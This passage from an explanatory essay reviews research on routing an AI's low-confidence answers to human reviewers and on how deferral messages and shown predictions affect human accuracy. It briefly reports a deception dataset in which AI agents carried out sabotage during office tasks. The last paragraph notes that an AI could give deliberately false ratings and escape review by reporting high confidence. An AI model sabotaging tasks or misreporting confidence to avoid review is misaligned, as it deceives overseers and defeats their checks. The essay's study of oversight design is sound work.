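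Finding an error is not the same as correcting it, and reviewers can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Suppose the staff answer the 200 questions themselves, without seeing the AI's answers, and get 70% of them right. That is 140 right answers. The AI had 180 of these questions right with an AUC2 of 0.50, 149 with 0.76 and 126 with 0.89. Routing therefore loses 40 right answers in the first case and 9 in the second, and gains 14 in the third. In general,

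change in accuracy = share of questions sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them).

Higher sensitivity helps because people then receive questions that the AI is more likely to get wrong. Checking more answers is not always better. With an AUC2 of 0.89, these staff would gain 24 right answers by taking only the 98 or so questions on which the AI is least confident, because the AI is more likely than they are to be right on the rest.

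*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly argues that when review time is limited, an answer's priority should depend on how likely it is to be wrong, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, how much harm it could do and what resources the review requires. In the paper's test, ranking by all four factors nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure when reviewers could check 20% of answers, but did better on another. The test relied on assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix, so it does not show how real reviewers would perform.

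A Swedish breast cancer screening trial shows how much work routing can save. Two radiologists usually read every scan. In the trial of 105,934 women, an AI scored the mammograms of about half of them from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Reading work was 44% lower in an interim analysis, as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports, and the final results showed 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings. The trial is good evidence for routing, although a radiologist still read every scan. It does not test metacognitive sensitivity, because the score measured cancer risk rather than the AI's confidence in its own answer.

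### Four more right answers out of 952

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested routing on a much wider range of tasks, using 1,886 questions from nine datasets covering expert knowledge, reasoning puzzles, fact-finding, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers used its most common answer and the average confidence stated with that answer. More than 420 people recruited online answered the same questions, three to five per question, and their majority answer counted as the human one.

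The researchers left one dataset out of the routing tests because the AI got 98% of it right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to choose the cut-offs and the other 952 to test them. On those 952, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%.

The simplest rule, which sent a question to people when the AI's confidence was below the cut-off, produced three more right answers than the AI alone. Two other rules also used people's confidence, and each produced four more, for an accuracy of 69.3%. Three of the four came from fact-finding questions and one from graduate-level science. Under all three rules, people need to answer only the questions where the AI's confidence is below the cut-off, though the two more complex rules discard some of those answers.

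A gain of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, barely more than the 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect.

They give two main reasons for the small gain. One is that people could correct few of the AI's errors. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78% accuracy. People were right on about 29% of the questions the AI got wrong and about 60% of those it got right, another case of the shared errors described in the previous section.

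The other reason the rules gained so little is that the confidence signal had weak sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would have been enough to gain the full 8.9 points, because sending raters a question that they and the AI both get wrong doesn't lower accuracy. The rules gained less than a twentieth of that. Better raters would increase the maximum possible gain, but a better confidence signal could have gained several points even with these raters.

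The AI's confidence had an AUC2 of 0.81 on 191 low-confidence questions from eight datasets, which seems to contradict this. But pooling datasets can raise AUC2 simply because confidence is lower on the harder ones. In the test portion of this set, the AI correctly answered none of the 11 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and six of the seven from a dataset about manipulative tutors. Lower confidence on the exam questions than on the tutor questions would raise AUC2, but it wouldn't help decide which answers a human should check, because the human majority also got all 11 exam questions wrong.

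The AI's confidence was least informative on the deception task, in which people and the AI read 306 transcripts and judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. All 39 ways tested for calculating that confidence had an AUC2 of about 0.50, which is chance level, so recalibrating the scores would not help identify which judgments a human should check.

People also had the most to contribute in detecting deception. In one of the three deception datasets, AI agents sometimes carried out sabotage while doing routine office work, and people and the AI disagreed on about 60% of the transcripts. Because the question had only two possible answers, one side was right in every disagreement, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy from 58% to about 80%. People tended to notice behavior that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI detected actions that departed from the agent's instructions.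 In the dataset about manipulative tutors, people noticed attempts to win a user's trust and the AI detected suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest routing such cases by the type of threat, which might work even where routing by confidence does not.

These results come from one model and from people without special expertise, who could use the internet and other AI tools. Experts might correct many more errors on graduate-level science. Most of the questions were also public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

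### Why routing worked for fact-checking

Routing did better in an earlier study of a single task. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. They trained an AI to search the web and judge whether each sentence was accurate. It made 50 attempts per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the most common verdict.

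The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority answer of about five raters was right 80.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced the AI's answer with the human majority's on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, an advantage of 10.8 percentage points. They made up 15% of all the sentences, so the formula above gives a gain of 0.15 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points.

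On the 122 low-confidence questions in Xu and colleagues' test set, the majority of human raters was right 35% of the time and the AI 38%. Sending people the AI's least confident answers cannot help much if people do no better on them than the AI.

The type of task explains much of this difference. A person who doubts a factual claim can look it up, but a web search is less help with a logic puzzle or an obscure exam question. Xu and colleagues' fact-finding questions fit this pattern: on the 20 low-confidence ones, people were right 45% of the time and the AI 30%. Routing those 20 to people raised accuracy across all 180 fact-finding questions from 86.7% to 88.3%. That is about the same gain as in the earlier study, but it amounts to only three questions.

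Jain and colleagues' test was also easier because they chose the 62% cut-off for how well it worked on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. This tends to make a result look better than it would on new data. They acknowledge this, and a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

An organization that wants a guarantee on new cases needs experts to judge some answers first. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) uses expert judgments on a sample of answers to set a cut-off that limits the error rate among unreviewed answers. On questions about financial documents, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as the experts judged more answers, while about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. With few judgments, the method could not rule out a high error rate, so it sent almost all answers to people for review.

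The cut-off also needs checking after deployment. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a system in which only expert review shows whether an answer was right. If every confident answer skips review, the organization never finds out that some of them are wrong. It could avoid this by also sending reviewers a small random sample of confident answers.

### What to tell people when the AI defers

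Designers of routing systems often estimate joint accuracy by combining AI answers with human answers from an earlier study. This assumes that people behave the same way when they know an AI has passed a question to them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues were among the first to test this assumption, in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021).

Their images came from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, and the task was to say whether an animal was present. The AI deferred on only 1% of images, which would cut a month of human review from about 302 hours to 3. For the experiment, the researchers chose 80 deferred images on which the AI was right exactly half the time. They showed these to 198 people with one of four kinds of message:

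| Did people learn that the AI had deferred? | Did people see its prediction? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 58.4% accuracy |
| yes | no | 61.9% accuracy, the highest of the four |
| no | yes | 41.9% accuracy on images the AI got wrong |
| yes | yes | lower accuracy than with the deferral message alone |

The deferral message may have helped by warning people that the image was difficult. The AI's prediction did harm because people and the AI tended to struggle with the same images. Most people already agreed with the AI on the images it got right, so its prediction could improve few answers. On images it got wrong, people were close to guessing, and the prediction pushed many of them toward the wrong answer.

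A newer study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a deferral message can also mislead. The researchers gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, and the AI made a separate prediction for each condition. One group of clinicians saw every prediction. For the other group, the researchers replaced all the wrong predictions and a few right ones with the message that the model "defers to you".

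| Decisions where the AI was wrong or deferred | Accuracy | Missed treatments | Unnecessary treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to their normal level, but missed treatments remained above theirs. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction about a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it, especially when the AI named another condition for the same patient. They had ticked a box confirming that deferral did not mean the condition was absent. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments increased by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may help, though the two groups also differed in age and profession.

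Both studies warn against showing the AI's conclusion on questions it has deferred. Xu and colleagues found the same problem when they showed people the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. On low-confidence questions, this raised individual accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% where the AI was right, but the rise from 19.3% to 24.6% where it was wrong was not significant. People adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

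Showing people an AI's evidence without its conclusion can work better than showing them both. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of assistance on sentences where the AI had low confidence, and only one significantly raised accuracy, from 69% to 73% for individual raters. It showed the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, but not its reasoning or verdict. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

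In a follow-up with more raters per sentence, routing combined with this evidence was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% for routing to unaided raters. Practice may explain some of the difference, because many raters had done the task before. In a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped. Showing these practiced raters the full output, with the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

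Showing people the AI's prediction may also add little once cases are routed well. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran a fact-checking experiment to find the best way to divide the work. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest along with the AI's prediction, but showing the prediction added negligible benefit beyond the routing. People also put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, which is a reason to automate those cases instead of asking someone to approve them.

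### Advice compared with independent judgments

Besides confidence, disagreement between a person and an AI is a signal that an answer needs a second look, as long as neither has seen the other's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a rule in which one person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie.

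The researchers compared this rule with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, including ones on skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and rearrest predictions. They combined the answers that people had given without AI in every possible pairing, and ran no new experiments. The tie-breaking rule was more accurate on all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

The difference arose in the roughly one-third of cases where the person and the AI disagreed. People who received advice tended to keep their own answer, adopting the AI's in only 34% of the cases where it was right. The second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of those cases. Advised people did better when the AI was wrong, rejecting its answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the second person. But the AI was right in more of the disagreements. Per 100 cases, having the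 second person decide instead of giving the first person advice would gain about eight right answers and lose about four.

People therefore separated good advice from bad only slightly. Adopting 34% of right answers and about 20% of wrong ones is about as good as following a confidence score with an AUC2 of 0.62. A more sensitive score might help people narrow the gap, but the comparison does not test this because only some of the datasets included AI confidence.

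Tie-breaking also uses more labor than routing by confidence. A person has to judge every case, and a second person has to judge between 22% and 49% of them, depending on the dataset. Part of the gain may come from adding the second person. Routing by confidence needs nobody for the cases where the AI is confident, so it suits an organization short of staff. Tie-breaking is a better fit where a person must judge every case anyway. A hospital, for example, could have its senior doctors judge only the disagreements.

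If everyone's errors are independent and both people have accuracy *p*, the tie-breaking rule is right with probability

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)θ,

where θ is the AI's accuracy. The first term covers cases where both people are right. The second covers cases where exactly one of them is right, so the AI's answer decides. The rule beats the AI alone only if the AI's log-odds of being right are less than twice each person's. For people who are 70% accurate, this means an AI below about 84%, and for people who are 80% accurate, an AI below about 94%. In one dataset, people could barely detect fake hotel reviews (51%) and the AI was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues found that some forms of AI advice with explanations beat tie-breaking there.

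### When the AI is more accurate than the available people

Routing can still help when the AI is more accurate than people overall, as it did in fact-checking, but fewer questions are worth sending to people as the AI improves. The table applies Li and Steyvers's model to 1,000 questions, assuming an AUC2 of 0.89 and people who are right 75% of the time, including on questions the AI gets wrong. A question goes to people only if they are more likely than the AI to be right.

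| AI accuracy | Questions sent to people | AI errors among them | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 272 | 152 of 200 | 8.4 |
| 90% | 119 | 59 of 100 | 2.9 |
| 95% | 46 | 21 of 50 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 3 | 1 of 10 | less than 0.1 |

As the AI improves, human review raises accuracy by less, and fewer answers are worth checking. An organization that kept sending people 272 questions in every 1,000 would eventually lose accuracy, because reviewers would overturn more right answers than wrong ones. The confidence cut-off therefore has to move too. A growing share of the remaining errors also goes unreviewed.

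More accurate reviewers slow this decline. If the AI is 95% accurate, reviewers who are right 90% of the time would receive about 126 questions and add 2.1 points, more than twice the gain from reviewers who are right 75% of the time. Training, expert reviewers and better evidence all become more valuable as the AI improves. Jain and colleagues found that practice made their raters much more accurate, and routing questions to the practiced raters still beat the AI alone, with an accuracy of 90.3%.

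Another AI could also check the doubtful answers. In *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*, Trinh, Pham and colleagues use meta-*d*′ to help decide which of several models to trust on a task, and report higher accuracy than any of the models alone. But in data from Shi and colleagues, AI models share more errors with each other than with people, so a second model may miss errors that a less accurate person would catch.

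Jain and colleagues expect human review to remain necessary for reasons other than average accuracy. People may be less vulnerable to tricks that exploit an AI's particular weaknesses, they are the authority on what people want, and an AI might deliberately give false ratings. Confidence-based routing offers little protection against deliberately false ratings, because an AI could avoid review by reporting high confidence.
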